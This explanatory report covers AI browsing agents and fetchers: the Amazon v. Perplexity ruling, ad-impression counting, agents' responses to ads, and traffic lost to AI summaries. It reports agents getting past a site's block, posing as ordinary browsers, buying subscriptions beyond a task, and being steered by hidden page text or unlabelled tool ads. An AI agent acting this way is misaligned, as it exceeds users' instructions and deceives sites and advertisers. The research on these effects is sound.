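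The ruling is narrower than "agents are browsers". The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It interpreted two anti-hacking statutes on a preliminary record and judged only whether Amazon was likely to win. It left contract and tort claims open, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. It also left open the possibility that, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself gains entry.

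Contract claims can matter a great deal. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public profiles from LinkedIn was not access "without authorization" under the CFAA. But hiQ later lost on LinkedIn's contract claim, Ropes & Gray note, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

These cases treat the three kinds of agent differently. The August ruling helps local browser agents. Its reasoning doesn't cover a fetcher that reads a public page, because the AI company's servers make the request, but *hiQ* gives the fetcher some protection. A hosted browser agent signed in to a user's account looks the most exposed, because the company's server contacts the site and the pages are behind a login. A court could well ask, as in *Power Ventures*, whether the site had agreed to the access.

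### What has happened since the ruling

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. A software industry association supported the request, complaining of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for the agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September.

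Amazon then amended its complaint and accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon alleges that server evidence contradicts something Perplexity told the court. If Amazon can prove that, and if the statement was about how Comet works, the panel's description of the system may be wrong.

At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about activity by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). So it is still undecided who visits Amazon when someone uses Comet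 on a phone.

### Two briefs on the same software

Outside groups had given the appeals court very different accounts of who was visiting Amazon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, wrote in support of Perplexity with Mozilla and three other organisations. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,200 American publishers, supported Amazon.

EFF and the News/Media Alliance disagree about what the agent is. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) divides Comet into a browser on the user's computer, an Assistant that works only inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. According to EFF, only the browser communicates with Amazon. The browser also handles the user's login, and the password stays on the user's device. The News/Media Alliance (2026) says the bot runs on Perplexity's servers, obtains information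 from Amazon's servers and returns it to Perplexity.

EFF and the Alliance describe the same loop. EFF calls the part that clicks the "Assistant", while the Alliance means the model that chooses where to click. EFF describes more exactly which computers exchange data, and the panel adopted its description. But the Alliance is right that information from a customer's account reaches Perplexity, even though the user's computer collects it from Amazon.

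They also disagreed about permission. The Alliance holds that users cannot "pass along" their access rights to another company once the site has told that company to stay out, and that users can bring an agent only if the site and the agent's developer have an agreement. Publishers care because a registration wall or paywall is meant to admit a known reader, and much of its value to advertisers and subscription departments depends on that reader being human.

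EFF replies that such a rule would let websites ban any software they disliked, including password managers and screen readers. It points to 2020, when Facebook threatened the makers of the Friendly Social Browser with anti-hacking claims over a tool that changed how Facebook looked to its users. A screen reader is very different from a shopping agent, but the Alliance's rule would treat them the same because it depends only on whether the site has expressly objected. Amazon might not welcome the rule either, because its "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' sites for Amazon customers.

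The panel did not settle this second dispute. It found that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, so it did not need to decide whose permission Perplexity would have required.

The two sides disagree less about public pages than their tone suggests. The Alliance accepts that reading only the parts of Amazon's site visible without logging in would not, in itself, violate the CFAA. EFF goes further and argues that a public product page remains public when a logged-in customer opens it. Neither brief gives a publisher grounds to accuse a fetcher of hacking for reading a dishwasher review that is free to everyone.

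### If someone cuts the connection

At the oral argument in June, Amazon's lawyer proposed a test in which a user tells the Assistant to buy the 12-pack and somebody then cuts the connection between the user's computer and Perplexity. The shopping stops. The lawyer argued that it should keep going if the user were the only one accessing Amazon.

On Educated Guesswork, Rescorla accepts that Perplexity's agent stops working when it is cut off from the company's servers, but he rejects the conclusion drawn from this. Perplexity runs its model on its own servers for commercial reasons. It could instead ship a less powerful model that runs on the user's machine, and the agent would then work without a connection to those servers. He doubts that Amazon would be any happier with that version.

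Amazon's test is also too broad. Opera Mini stops working if Opera's servers go down, yet people still regard it as their browser. The shopping depends just as much on the user's instruction. The test does show that Perplexity takes a continuing part in the visit, unlike a company that sells a program and has no further role in running it.

Rescorla's reply also raises a problem for the court's reasoning. He thinks where the model runs hardly matters to who is responsible, partly because Perplexity can update the software on users' computers whenever it likes. One could say much the same about where the browser runs. A local agent and a hosted one might take the same instruction, use the same account and press the same buttons, yet the panel's reasoning protects only the developer of the local one. Wu (2026) makes this objection in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary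 in a Harvard law journal, and points out that agents are increasingly moving to their developers' servers.

The panel's approach has some merit, but it doesn't show that the user directed what the agent did. A court can find out which computer sent a request, and a user whose own machine does the browsing can watch it, close the window, and keep the password on that machine. These are reasons to prefer local agents.

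Rescorla warns that a developer could send its own requests through a user's browser. Those requests would also carry the user's cookies and come from the user's address. He does not accuse Perplexity of this, but some companies that collect web data route their requests through other people's home connections.

Wu would ask whose task the agent is carrying out instead of looking at its architecture. A developer would normally inherit the user's permission to enter while the agent was working for the user, wherever the developer's servers were, but would lose it by using the session for its own purposes. The idea comes from agency law, the law on people who act for others, under which an employer is generally not liable for what an employee does while away on personal business.

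This fits ordinary intuitions better than the location of a server does. If Perplexity looks up batteries because the user wants some, the user is visiting the shop. If it also used the session to build a price database, Perplexity would be visiting too. But the shop never sees the user's instruction. Wu answers that the shop's engineers can examine the requests that reach its servers, and that the rest can come out in a lawsuit. A small review site, unlike Amazon, probably can't afford one.

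Older cases about machines that act for customers don't support a single conclusion. Eric Goldman, a law professor, discusses two of them in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In *Cablevision*, which concerned a company that offered video recording as a service, the court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button, even though the company supplied the system. That helps developers of hosted agents, who also supply a system for customers to use. But a Cablevision customer chose a particular programme, while someone who asks an agent for the cheapest 12-pack leaves much of the choice to the model.

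In the other case, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), Ticketmaster won against the software supplier itself. Goldman calls the facts murky, but as he understands them, RMG gave ticket brokers software for grabbing scarce tickets and went on helping them, for instance by relaying their requests through many IP addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. He wonders whether the August ruling would have made Ticketmaster sue the brokers instead, or whether *RMG* shows that Amazon should win on other legal grounds. He suggests that a software provider becomes the legally relevant actor when its help crosses some "undefined and currently invisible line".

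That line seems likely to fall at help with evading blocks. According to the News/Media Alliance, Amazon blocked the Assistant until Perplexity released an update that got past the block. Wu replies that the update only let users finish tasks they had asked for, on accounts they were entitled to use. But Perplexity, rather than any shopper, decided to get past the block.

If the user is the visitor, the user may also be the one who has broken the site's terms. Amazon apparently suspended some customers' accounts at first and then reversed course, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. The developer may be liable too. IAPP cites *Ryanair v. Booking*, in which a court held that a company that directs or induces someone else's unauthorised access can be liable for it.

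### How closely the user directed the visit

Suppose, then, that the user did start the visit. They may still have had very little to do with what happened next.

The user most clearly directs the visit when they paste a link into a chat and ask for a summary of the page. As with the addresses people give NotebookLM, the user has chosen the site and the page, and the software makes one request.

More often the user asks a question and the model chooses the pages. Agency law has a reasonable way of handling this. An agent's authority covers acts "necessary or incidental" to what the person wants, as Wu explains, so the person need not approve every step. If someone asks for the cheapest 12-pack of batteries, opening the product pages for several brands is part of the task, even if the user has never heard of some of them. Reading the shop's entire battery range, or returning every hour after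 the user has bought a pack, is not part of the task.

But an errand can be entirely the user's and still burden the site. A person comparing batteries might lose patience after four or five pages. Software doesn't get tired, and it can request fifty pages in the time a person needs to read one. Each request uses the site's resources, whether or not a human asked the original question. The News/Media Alliance complains of added bandwidth costs and degraded service, although it is writing about disguised bots in general, many of which serve no user.

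The number of fetches per question affects the argument that a thousand people asking questions are a thousand users. If each question leads to one fetch, the site receives a thousand requests, much as it would from a thousand readers, but at twenty fetches per question it receives twenty thousand. Site owners can't tell these cases apart from server logs when a fetcher sends no user's cookies, so the 11,100 daily requests from ChatGPT-User that Search Engine Journal counted on one site could come from 11,100 people or a few hundred. The AI companies know the ratio, and a developer who wants fetches to count as human visits should be willing to publish it, because the comparison with a browser is much easier to accept at two pages a question than at fifty.

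Signed-in agents are easier to limit than fetchers. A shop can see how many pages one account has requested and slow that account down, whether a person or an agent is using it. With a fetcher, the site can usually set a limit only for the whole AI company, which treats a user who wants one page the same as a user whose question set off a long search.

### What daily rhythms show about who is asking

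Lester found that traffic from the ChatGPT and Perplexity fetchers dips at night, which is the best evidence that people are behind many of these fetches, although the Asia-Pacific region fits the pattern less well. The crawlers' traffic spikes and dips irregularly, which to Lester looks more like groups of servers restarting. In October 2025, when he was writing, fetcher traffic on Akamai's network was growing faster than training-crawler traffic.

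The rhythm of the requests shows that human activity sets their timing, but it doesn't establish Lester's conclusion that sites must treat fetchers as users too. The curve would have the same shape whether every question led to one fetch or thirty. It would also look much the same if thousands of people had scheduled a task for eight each morning and weren't present when it ran.

Claude-User's traffic lacks a daily rhythm, which is a reason not to rely on the category. The cause could be software that calls Claude automatically at all hours or a user base spread evenly around the world, though regional figures make the second explanation less likely. Site operators can run the same check on their own logs to see whether people are behind a particular fetcher, if the site has enough visitors for a pattern to show.

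### Browsers also fetch pages nobody has opened

Browsers, like agents, sometimes load pages that the user hasn't asked for. Many browsers *prefetch*, which means they load a page because the user seems likely to want it next. A site can mark the next page of an article as a good candidate, and Chrome may begin loading a page while the user is still typing its address. If the guess is wrong, the site has served a page that nobody opens.

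Browser prefetching only partly resembles an agent's page fetches. Prefetching follows what a person is doing at that moment, usually involves few pages, and aims to show them a page in full. Chrome also labels its prefetch requests with a header called Sec-Purpose, so a site can refuse them to avoid overloading a busy server and still serve readers who click. An AI company could label its fetches in a similar way to separate the page a user named from the pages its model chose.

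Scheduled tasks are further from an ordinary user visit than prefetching is. A user might tell Claude in Chrome to check the price of the 12-pack every morning until it falls below a certain figure. The user chose the shop and the product and wants the result, so each check is clearly made on their behalf. But nobody is at the keyboard, and an instruction typed in January may still be producing requests in June, after the user has forgotten it. Programs that collect news feeds have worked like this for decades without much complaint, but feeds are designed for software to check with little load on the server, while a product page may take dozens of requests to load. The shop might tolerate one such visit a day from a customer who will eventually buy. If the assistant checks every five minutes, it makes 288 visits a day for one person, who may not know how often it checks.

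## What happens to advertising when software reads the page

A shop can tolerate an agent's repeated price checks if the customer eventually buys something, but a site funded by advertising earns its money from individual page views. Whether it earns anything from an agent's visit depends on how far the agent gets through the steps that load an advertisement, count it and bill for it.

### How an advertisement reaches the page

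On the dishwasher review page, a script requests an advertisement for an empty slot from the publisher's ad server, which often fills the slot by auction. In an auction, companies that buy on behalf of advertisers receive a *bid request*, a short message describing the slot, the page and the browser, including its IP address and user-agent string. *Is This the Death of Open Web Programmatic?* (2026), a white paper from the Danish advertising network STEP Network, says they have between 200 and 1,400 milliseconds to answer. The browser then displays the winner's advertisement.

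Advertisers usually pay for such displays by the thousand impressions, and for sponsored search results by the click. Several companies along the chain count impressions separately, and not all at the same moment. In some setups Google Ad Manager, a widely used ad server, counts an impression when it selects an advertisement, before the browser has received it, according to Google's *IAB compliance*. A stricter measure, the *viewable impression*, normally requires half of the advertisement to be visible in the browser window for one second. The measuring script can detect where the advertisement sits in the window, but not whether anyone is looking at it.

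A fetcher that takes only the page's text never runs the ad script, so it triggers no ad request, auction or impression. A hosted browser agent does run the script, and can produce a viewable impression on a server with nobody watching. A local browser agent does the same in the user's own browser, and its bid requests look like the user's. Both kinds of browser agent can also click ads.

### Five visits to the same page

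Suppose the review page has four ad slots, and each earns the publisher $5 per thousand impressions. Loading all four ads then earns 4 × $5 ÷ 1,000 = $0.02. These prices are illustrative, and the table assumes that every slot is sold, the visitor scrolls far enough to load all four, and the ad blocker stops every ad.

| Visitor | Ads requested | Impressions counted | Ads a person sees | Publisher earns |
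|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 | 4 | Up to 4 | $0.02 |
| Person with an ad blocker | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Text fetcher | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Hosted browser agent | 4 | 4, or 0 if a filter recognises the agent | 0 | $0.02 or $0 |
| Local browser agent, user watching | 4 | 4, or 0 if a filter recognises the agent | Up to 4 | $0.02 or $0 |

Judged by advertising income alone, the text fetcher and the person with an ad blocker are the same visitor.

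With the hosted agent, either the advertisers or the publisher can lose money. If the impressions count, the publisher gets its two cents, but the advertisers have paid for four ads that nobody saw. If a filter removes the impressions, the publisher earns no ad revenue for serving the page. When an agent opens twenty such pages to answer one question, the amount at stake is $0.40.

The last row depends on what "watching" means. Someone supervising a local agent may be looking at the chat panel, and the agent may leave each page after a few seconds. When the same agent runs a scheduled task unattended, nobody sees the advertisements, but the bid requests look the same.

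### What agents do with the advertisements they load

An advertisement that no person sees might still be worth something if it influences the software that makes the choice. Stöckl and Nitu (2025), in *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, tested this on a mock hotel-booking site with a banner and sponsored listings. They gave each of four agents ten tasks, such as booking a romantic holiday, and ran each task ten times. Three agents used Browser Use, open-source software that passes a page's underlying structure to a model. The fourth, OpenAI's hosted browser agent Operator, worked from screenshots. In a second round, they replaced the banner's text with an image and ran the three Browser Use agents again.

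| Agent | Banner clicks, text banner | Sponsored clicks, text banner | Banner clicks, image banner | Sponsored clicks, image banner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 12 | 18 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 3 | 47 | 4 |
| Operator | 47 | 20 | Not reported | Not reported |

GPT-4o completed 56 bookings through the text banner, so a hotel paying by the click would have had little reason to object. But the banner offered a romantic luxury stay in Paris, which was close to what most of the tasks asked for. When the task asked for something cheap, the models chose a €139-a-night hotel at least 90% of the time. The agents used the advertisement as information when it answered the request. An advertiser can learn little from this about the value of an ad unrelated to the task, such as a car insurance banner beside a dishwasher review.

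A news site is a harder test, because readers go there for something other than the advertisements. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) copied the site of the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung and ran the same three models on it 100 times each. Forty of each model's runs involved taking out a subscription, and several advertisements on the page led to the subscription form. The models mostly clicked an "Order Now" strip fixed to the bottom of the window or the "Subscribe" link at the top, and none clicked the banners at the side.

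The researchers then removed the strip and tried to make the side banners attract more clicks. Drawing a button into the banner's image produced no clicks in ten runs per model. Adding a real button to the page's code produced seven clicks each from Claude and GPT-4o and five from Gemini, while Operator still used the link at the top. Adding off-screen text that described the banner as clickable produced even more, with nine clicks from Claude and ten from each of the others. Browser Use gives a model little information about an advertisement that is only a picture, much as a screen reader gives little to a blind person. The models also scrolled very little, averaging between 0.7 and 2.5 scrolls per run when looking for a discount code far down the page. Many sites request their lower advertisements only when a reader scrolls near them, so a real agent may trigger fewer than the four in the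 worked example.

One advertisement offered a discounted subscription with a chance to win a trip, and the agents' task was to enter any sweepstake on the site. Claude and GPT-4o bought the subscription in all ten runs and Gemini in seven, using card details that the researchers had supplied. The advertiser may welcome these purchases, but a user who wanted a free prize draw would not.

When Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep Comet out because agents "don't have eyeballs" for the advertising on its site, Shepparton News reported. That is a fair account of Amazon's motive if agents ignore paid placement, but Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* that they don't entirely ignore it. The researchers used a mock shopping page showing eight products in two rows and randomly varied the positions, prices,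 ratings and tags, with 500 layouts for each of eight kinds of product.

They then estimated how each feature changed a product's odds of selection relative to the others on the page. With Claude Sonnet 4, the "Sponsored" tag had a coefficient of −0.135, which multiplies those odds by *e*^−0.135, or about 0.87, and lowers a 10% chance of selection to 8.9%. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same chance falls to 8.0% and 7.9%. Position mattered far more. With Claude, a product chosen 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner was chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. A seller who pays for a sponsored listing is mainly buying a better position, so the listing could still be worth buying when the shopper is an agent.

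None of these experiments tested Comet's shopping on the real Amazon, and all of them used models released in 2025 or earlier. Results can change quickly with new versions. Allouah and colleagues found that one update shifted Gemini's preference from the bottom row to the top.

### How the advertising industry classifies agents

Advertisers do not want to pay for *invalid* traffic, a category broader than fraud. The Media Rating Council, an American body that sets standards for measuring audiences, avoids the word "fraud" because intent is often impossible to prove. A program that collects pages to classify them may be legitimate, but its visits are still invalid for counting ad views.

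The Council's standards divide this traffic into general and sophisticated. Simple checks can catch *general* invalid traffic. For example, publishers can clean up their figures using IAB UK's *International IAB/ABC Spiders and Bots list*, a monthly list of known robots' user-agent strings. *Sophisticated* invalid traffic resembles human visits and takes more analysis to find. Azad and Waters (2026) explain in *Seeing Beyond the Headlines* that the bot-detection company HUMAN flags every self-declared agent as general invalid traffic and undeclared automation as sophisticated.

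Payment under that scheme doesn't depend on whether the user is watching. The publisher may earn nothing from a local agent that identifies itself honestly, even if the agent's user sees all four advertisements on the review page. It gets its two cents if the agent passes as Chrome. A publisher therefore has a short-term reason to prefer agents that pose as ordinary browsers, although advertisers who discover this will pay less for its pages.

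The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (July 2026) lists "human-involved" exposure through agents among the grey areas that new standards should address, with work continuing into early 2027. Mark Zagorski, who runs the measurement company DoubleVerify, argues in *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human* that "invalid traffic" is the wrong term for trusted agents acting for real people. His company would profit from a new category that needed measuring. The Australian branch of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, advises publishers to restrict live AI agents on pages funded by advertising and brands to let them read product pages, according to PPC Land's *IAB Australia forces every crawler into one of four verdicts*.

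Any classification depends on someone recognising the traffic, and an experiment by STEP Network suggests that this can easily fail. In June 2026 the company used scripts, with no AI model, to imitate readers in automated Chrome sessions on three Danish publishers' sites. It had the owners' permission and bought the advertising space with its own money. The marketplace and the buying platform billed for all 3,114 impressions that STEP's campaign bought. A month later the publishers' ad server had removed 389 of the 19,962 impressions it had counted across the test, or 1.95%, but neither the marketplace nor the buying platform had changed its figures. STEP is developing a rival way of selling advertisements and tested only one route through the market. Still, an agent in somebody's own browser should be harder to detect than these scripts, which ran on a single machine.

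The amounts involved are probably still modest. PPC Land reported that agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in HUMAN's data for December 2025, while training crawlers made up 74%. DoubleVerify's *Swat That Bot?* (2025) reports that AI bots accounted for up to 15% of clicks on ads that had no protection against them. But that figure is a maximum, includes scrapers that serve no user, and comes from a company that sells such protection. Azad and Waters, whose employer sells similar services, write that agents are not yet a main source of advertising abuse.

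### The comparison with ad blockers

Publishers object that they pay to produce and serve a page but get no attention to sell when software reads it. The News/Media Alliance adds that affiliate links work only when a human follows them and buys. That claim seems too strong for local agents, which can follow an affiliate link and complete the purchase, though the shop may refuse to pay commission on it.

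Defenders of agents reply that a person with an ad blocker also reads pages without seeing advertisements. Rescorla's argument for user control, published on Educated Guesswork, applies to both ad blockers and agents.

This reply addresses the publisher's complaint, but not the advertiser's. An ad blocker prevents the ad from being requested, so the advertiser doesn't pay for it. A hosted agent that loads four ads and passes for a person costs the advertisers two cents for ads nobody sees. The developer could avoid this by blocking ads in the hosted browser, but the publisher would then lose the revenue, just as it does when a person uses an ad blocker.

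Publishers have challenged ad blockers in German courts for more than a decade. Axel Springer, which publishes the newspapers *Bild* and *Die Welt*, sued Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, for unfair competition. In April 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled for Eyeo. It reasoned that users decide for themselves whether to run the blocker, and that a publisher can defend itself, for example by shutting out people who refuse to switch it off. *Bild* had been doing so since 2015. Because the ruling rests partly on publishers' freedom to shut users out, a developer who relies on it to defend an agent should expect sites to be free to shut out agents too.

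Axel Springer then tried copyright law. When a browser loads a page, it builds a working model of the page in memory, and the blocker changes what the browser builds or displays. Axel Springer argued that the page's code is a computer program and that the blocker alters it without permission. A Hamburg appeals court rejected this in 2023, reasoning that the blocker affects how the program runs but leaves the program intact. On 31 July 2025 the Federal Court of Justice set aside much of that judgment. It could not rule out that copyright protects some of the code the browser generates, or that the blocker modifies it, so it sent the case back to Hamburg for more detailed findings. Mozilla warned soon afterwards that the argument could threaten other browser extensions that change pages, including accessibility extensions.

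The 2025 ruling reopened a question that lower courts had twice decided in Eyeo's favor, but it did not ban ad blockers. The copyright argument would also affect agents unevenly, because a text fetcher doesn't run the page's program. A victory for Axel Springer on this point could therefore restrict a person's ad blocker but not the fetcher.

Publishers also lose advertising income to ad blockers. Blockthrough, a company that helps publishers show advertisements to people who use blockers, estimated that about 912 million people were blocking them in mid-2023, or roughly one in six internet users. Surveys that count anyone who blocks advertisements at least some of the time give figures closer to a third. If one in six page loads comes from someone with a blocker, a thousand loads of the review page earn about $16.67 instead of $20. If text fetchers then replace half of the remaining readers,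 the income falls to about $8.33. A publisher can ask someone with an ad blocker to subscribe or switch the blocker off, but a person who sends a fetcher never sees the request.

### Advertisements inside the assistant

Unlike an ad blocker, which usually leaves an empty space, an AI assistant can sell its own advertising. OpenAI first tested ads on American users of ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans. The ads appear below the conversation, are clearly labelled, match its subject and do not influence the answer, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. OpenAI has since let businesses buy ads through a self-service system, which it announced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*. Perplexity tried sponsored follow-up questions but has reportedly phased them out, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

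Someone who asks about quiet dishwashers may therefore miss all four advertisements on the review page and see one from a manufacturer under the answer. The AI company then earns the advertising revenue instead of the publisher. The browser Brave also blocks sites' advertisements and sells its own, and in 2016 a group of American newspaper publishers threatened legal action over its plan to replace their advertisements with its own. Brave is still a browser, so selling advertisements does not rule out treating an assistant as one. But it does make it harder for the developer to argue that skipping the publisher's advertisements is purely a service to the user.

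*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that publishers attach advertisements to their pages as structured data, and that the assistant show one to the user along with its answer. The system would count an impression when the advertisement reached a person, and the publisher would get the revenue. This would solve the problem of unseen impressions, but the paper concedes that an assistant's developer has little reason to display advertisements that compete with its own.

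Some advertisements already reach agents less visibly, through the outside tools they call. Many assistants connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. A tool can include a paid recommendation in its results, which the model may or may not pass on to the user. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef and Montazer, 2026) found advertisements on only 0.57% of 101,363 publicly reachable tool connections, but just 9.3% of those advertisements were explicitly labeled as sponsored. Without a label, the model may be unable to tell that a recommendation was paid for, and the user may take it for the assistant's own advice.

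## Whether readers still reach the site after a summary

A text fetcher that reads a dishwasher review earns the publisher nothing directly, but the publisher can still benefit if the person who asked the question then opens the page. Googlebot doesn't look at advertisements either, but publishers have long let it in because Google sends them readers. How much a publisher loses to an AI assistant therefore depends on how many people visit after reading the answer and how many would have visited without it.

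### Showing a page and answering from it

A browser shows the reader the publisher's page, with the reviewer's words, the site's name, links to its other reviews and whatever the publisher is selling. An assistant writes its own answer instead. For the dishwasher, it might read a review, the manufacturer's specifications and a forum thread, then write three sentences that give the noise level and mention that some owners complain about the pump. It usually links to the three pages, but the user may have no reason to open them. *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI* (McKay and Spina, 2026) calls such links "a kind of optional extra to the main answer".

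If someone opens a review in Chrome and then asks Claude to summarise it, the publisher still gets a visit because the page has already loaded. The publisher loses a reader when the answer comes first and the person no longer needs to open the page.

Reader mode is clearly different from this, because the person still reads the publisher's full text at the publisher's address. Translation comes closer, because the reader may not see any of the publisher's own sentences. But a translation follows the original from beginning to end, and someone who reads a translated review has still read that review. So a browser needn't pass on the publisher's exact words. It matters more whether the user receives the whole of one page or a selection from several.

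An AI summary is most like a briefing from a human assistant. An employer who asks an assistant to look into dishwashers also gets a few sentences drawn from several sources, and rarely opens the sources. Publishers have never had much reason to object, because the assistant also visits the site, and may subscribe or remember the review when buying a dishwasher. ChatGPT's fetcher won't do either, and ChatGPT offers this service to anybody, while few people have a human assistant.

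### How often people click through from an assistant

Much of the evidence on assistants comes from TollBit, which sells AI access to publishers' sites and so benefits if publishers conclude that free access brings them nothing. Its founders expect payments for this access to become publishers' main source of revenue (Tobitt, 2026, *Publishers urged to embrace future where bot readers provide majority of revenue*).

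TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) reports that the click-through rate from AI platforms fell from 0.8% to 0.27% for publishers without licensing deals. According to Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren't slowing web scraping*, this happened between the second and fourth quarters of 2025. Publishers with deals had higher rates but a larger drop, from 8.8% in the first quarter to 1.33% in the fourth.

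These rates are probably visits divided by pages fetched, not by answers given. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) puts the rate below 1% and reports that assistants made 135 real-time fetches for each visitor they sent, which works out to 0.74%. If the rates are per fetch, 0.27% means one visitor for about every 370 fetches.

The 0.27% rate of visits per fetch can understate how often users click through. If an assistant reads five pages for each question, 1,000 questions produce 5,000 fetches and, at 0.27%, 13.5 visits. Users then click through on as many as 1.35% of questions, though publishers still get a visitor after only 0.27% of fetches. The rate can also overstate how often users click through, because an assistant that keeps a page for a while can answer several people from one fetch.

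TollBit's more recent numbers use another denominator, the visits that sites receive from other sites and apps. AI apps supplied 0.05% of those visits in Europe and 0.16% in North America in the first half of 2026, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. These shares would stay tiny even if everyone who used an assistant clicked, as long as far more people used Google. The same report gives 227 AI bot visits per human referral in Europe in the second quarter, up from 150 in the first. This ratio covers AI bots in general, so crawlers may be inflating it. Some visits from assistants also probably go uncounted, because a site learns where a visitor came from only if the visitor's software passes that on.

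Click-throughs also vary by subject. TollBit found that pages about consumer technology and lifestyle got far fewer visitors per fetch than professional or entertainment pages did. Its explanation is that people looking up consumer technology and lifestyle topics often need only an answer. For example, someone who wants to know whether a dishwasher is quiet may well be satisfied to learn that it runs at 42 decibels.

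None of these figures measures how many visits a site has lost, which requires following people to see what they stop doing. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) reports that Padilla and colleagues did this for standalone chatbots, and found that people who started using them made fewer searches and fewer visits to smaller websites. This is more direct evidence of lost visits than any click-through rate, but it covers all chatbot use, including questions the chatbot answers without fetching a page.

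### What search summaries have done to clicks

Researchers know more about AI Overviews, Google's search summaries, but these differ from a fetch that a user has requested. Google places the summary above the results whether or not the searcher wanted one, and the ordinary links stay on the page. Someone who asks ChatGPT may never see a list of results. The studies of summaries are better designed than TollBit's counts, but they measure a smaller change to what the reader sees.

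The Pew Research Center tracked 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. According to Particle.news' *Google AI Overviews Halve Clicks as Google and Pew Disagree on Impact*, 18% of the searches produced a summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary about 1% of the time. Google called the study unrepresentative.

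Pew's comparison has a weakness apart from Google's objection, because Google decides which searches get a summary and may choose questions that people would have settled without a click anyway. The method for detecting clicks could also introduce errors. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which reports the same 15% and 8%, inferred each click from the next address the person visited, and counted a click on a summary's source only if the address matched one of the first three sources.

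A randomized experiment can separate the effect of summaries from differences between the searches that get them and those that don't. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, observed about a thousand people over two weeks and randomly varied whether they saw the summaries. In revised June results reported by PPC Land, summaries cut clicks on unpaid results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches ending without a click by 34.5%, while clicks on advertisements stayed flat. Agarwal and Sen's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* reports that the summaries did not make people more satisfied with their searches. All 1,065 participants used Chrome on a desktop computer, and people may behave differently on phones.

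The effect on any one site can be much smaller than 39.8%, or even positive. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites an estimate that summaries reduced daily traffic to exposed Wikipedia articles by about 15%. That figure counts all of an article's readers, including those who didn't come from search. Reddit seems to have gained readers, possibly because the summaries cite it so often. Search Engine Journal reports that Wikipedia rose from seventh to third among the sites people in Europe visit from search in the year to mid-2026, though a site can lose visits and still rise in the rankings if others lose more.

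Click-through on searches with summaries may have recovered somewhat since these studies. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that it rebounded by 85% in the first two months of 2026 (*Search Engine Land and Other Search Pubs Cite Seer's 2026 CTR AIO*, 2026). If the rate started at 1%, an 85% rise would bring it to only 1.85%.

### Putting a price on the missing visits

An assistant might answer 1,000 questions about dishwashers from one publisher's review. At the two cents of advertising income per visit used in the earlier examples, the publisher would have earned $20 if every question had once brought a visit, and would now earn $0.20 if 1% of the people click through.

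The $20 assumes that everyone who asked the assistant would otherwise have opened this review. Some would have read a different review, and some wouldn't have bothered to look. If only 300 of the 1,000 would have visited, the publisher would have earned $6, and its loss is $5.80. In general:

loss = questions × value of a visit × (share who would have visited − share who click through)

| People who would have visited, out of 1,000 | Income without the assistant | Income at 1% click-through | Loss |
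|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20.00 | $0.20 | $19.80 |
| 300 | $6.00 | $0.20 | $5.80 |
| 100 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $1.80 |
| 10 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0 |

The click-through rate hardly affects the loss, though it gets most of the attention in this debate. With 300 likely visitors, halving the rate from 1% to 0.5% adds ten cents to the loss, while lowering the number of likely visitors to 200 reduces the loss by two dollars.

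Nobody can directly observe how many readers still reach a site after seeing a summary, but Google searches give a rough idea. *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (The Blog Herald, 2026) reports that 68% of Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to any website, compared with about 60% in 2024 and 49% in 2019. So 1,000 searches led to clicks about 510 times in 2019 and 320 times in early 2026, shared among all websites. A publisher would want to compare against 2019, before Google's summaries existed, but a developer would point out that people had been clicking less for years before the summaries, as Google answered more questions on the results page.

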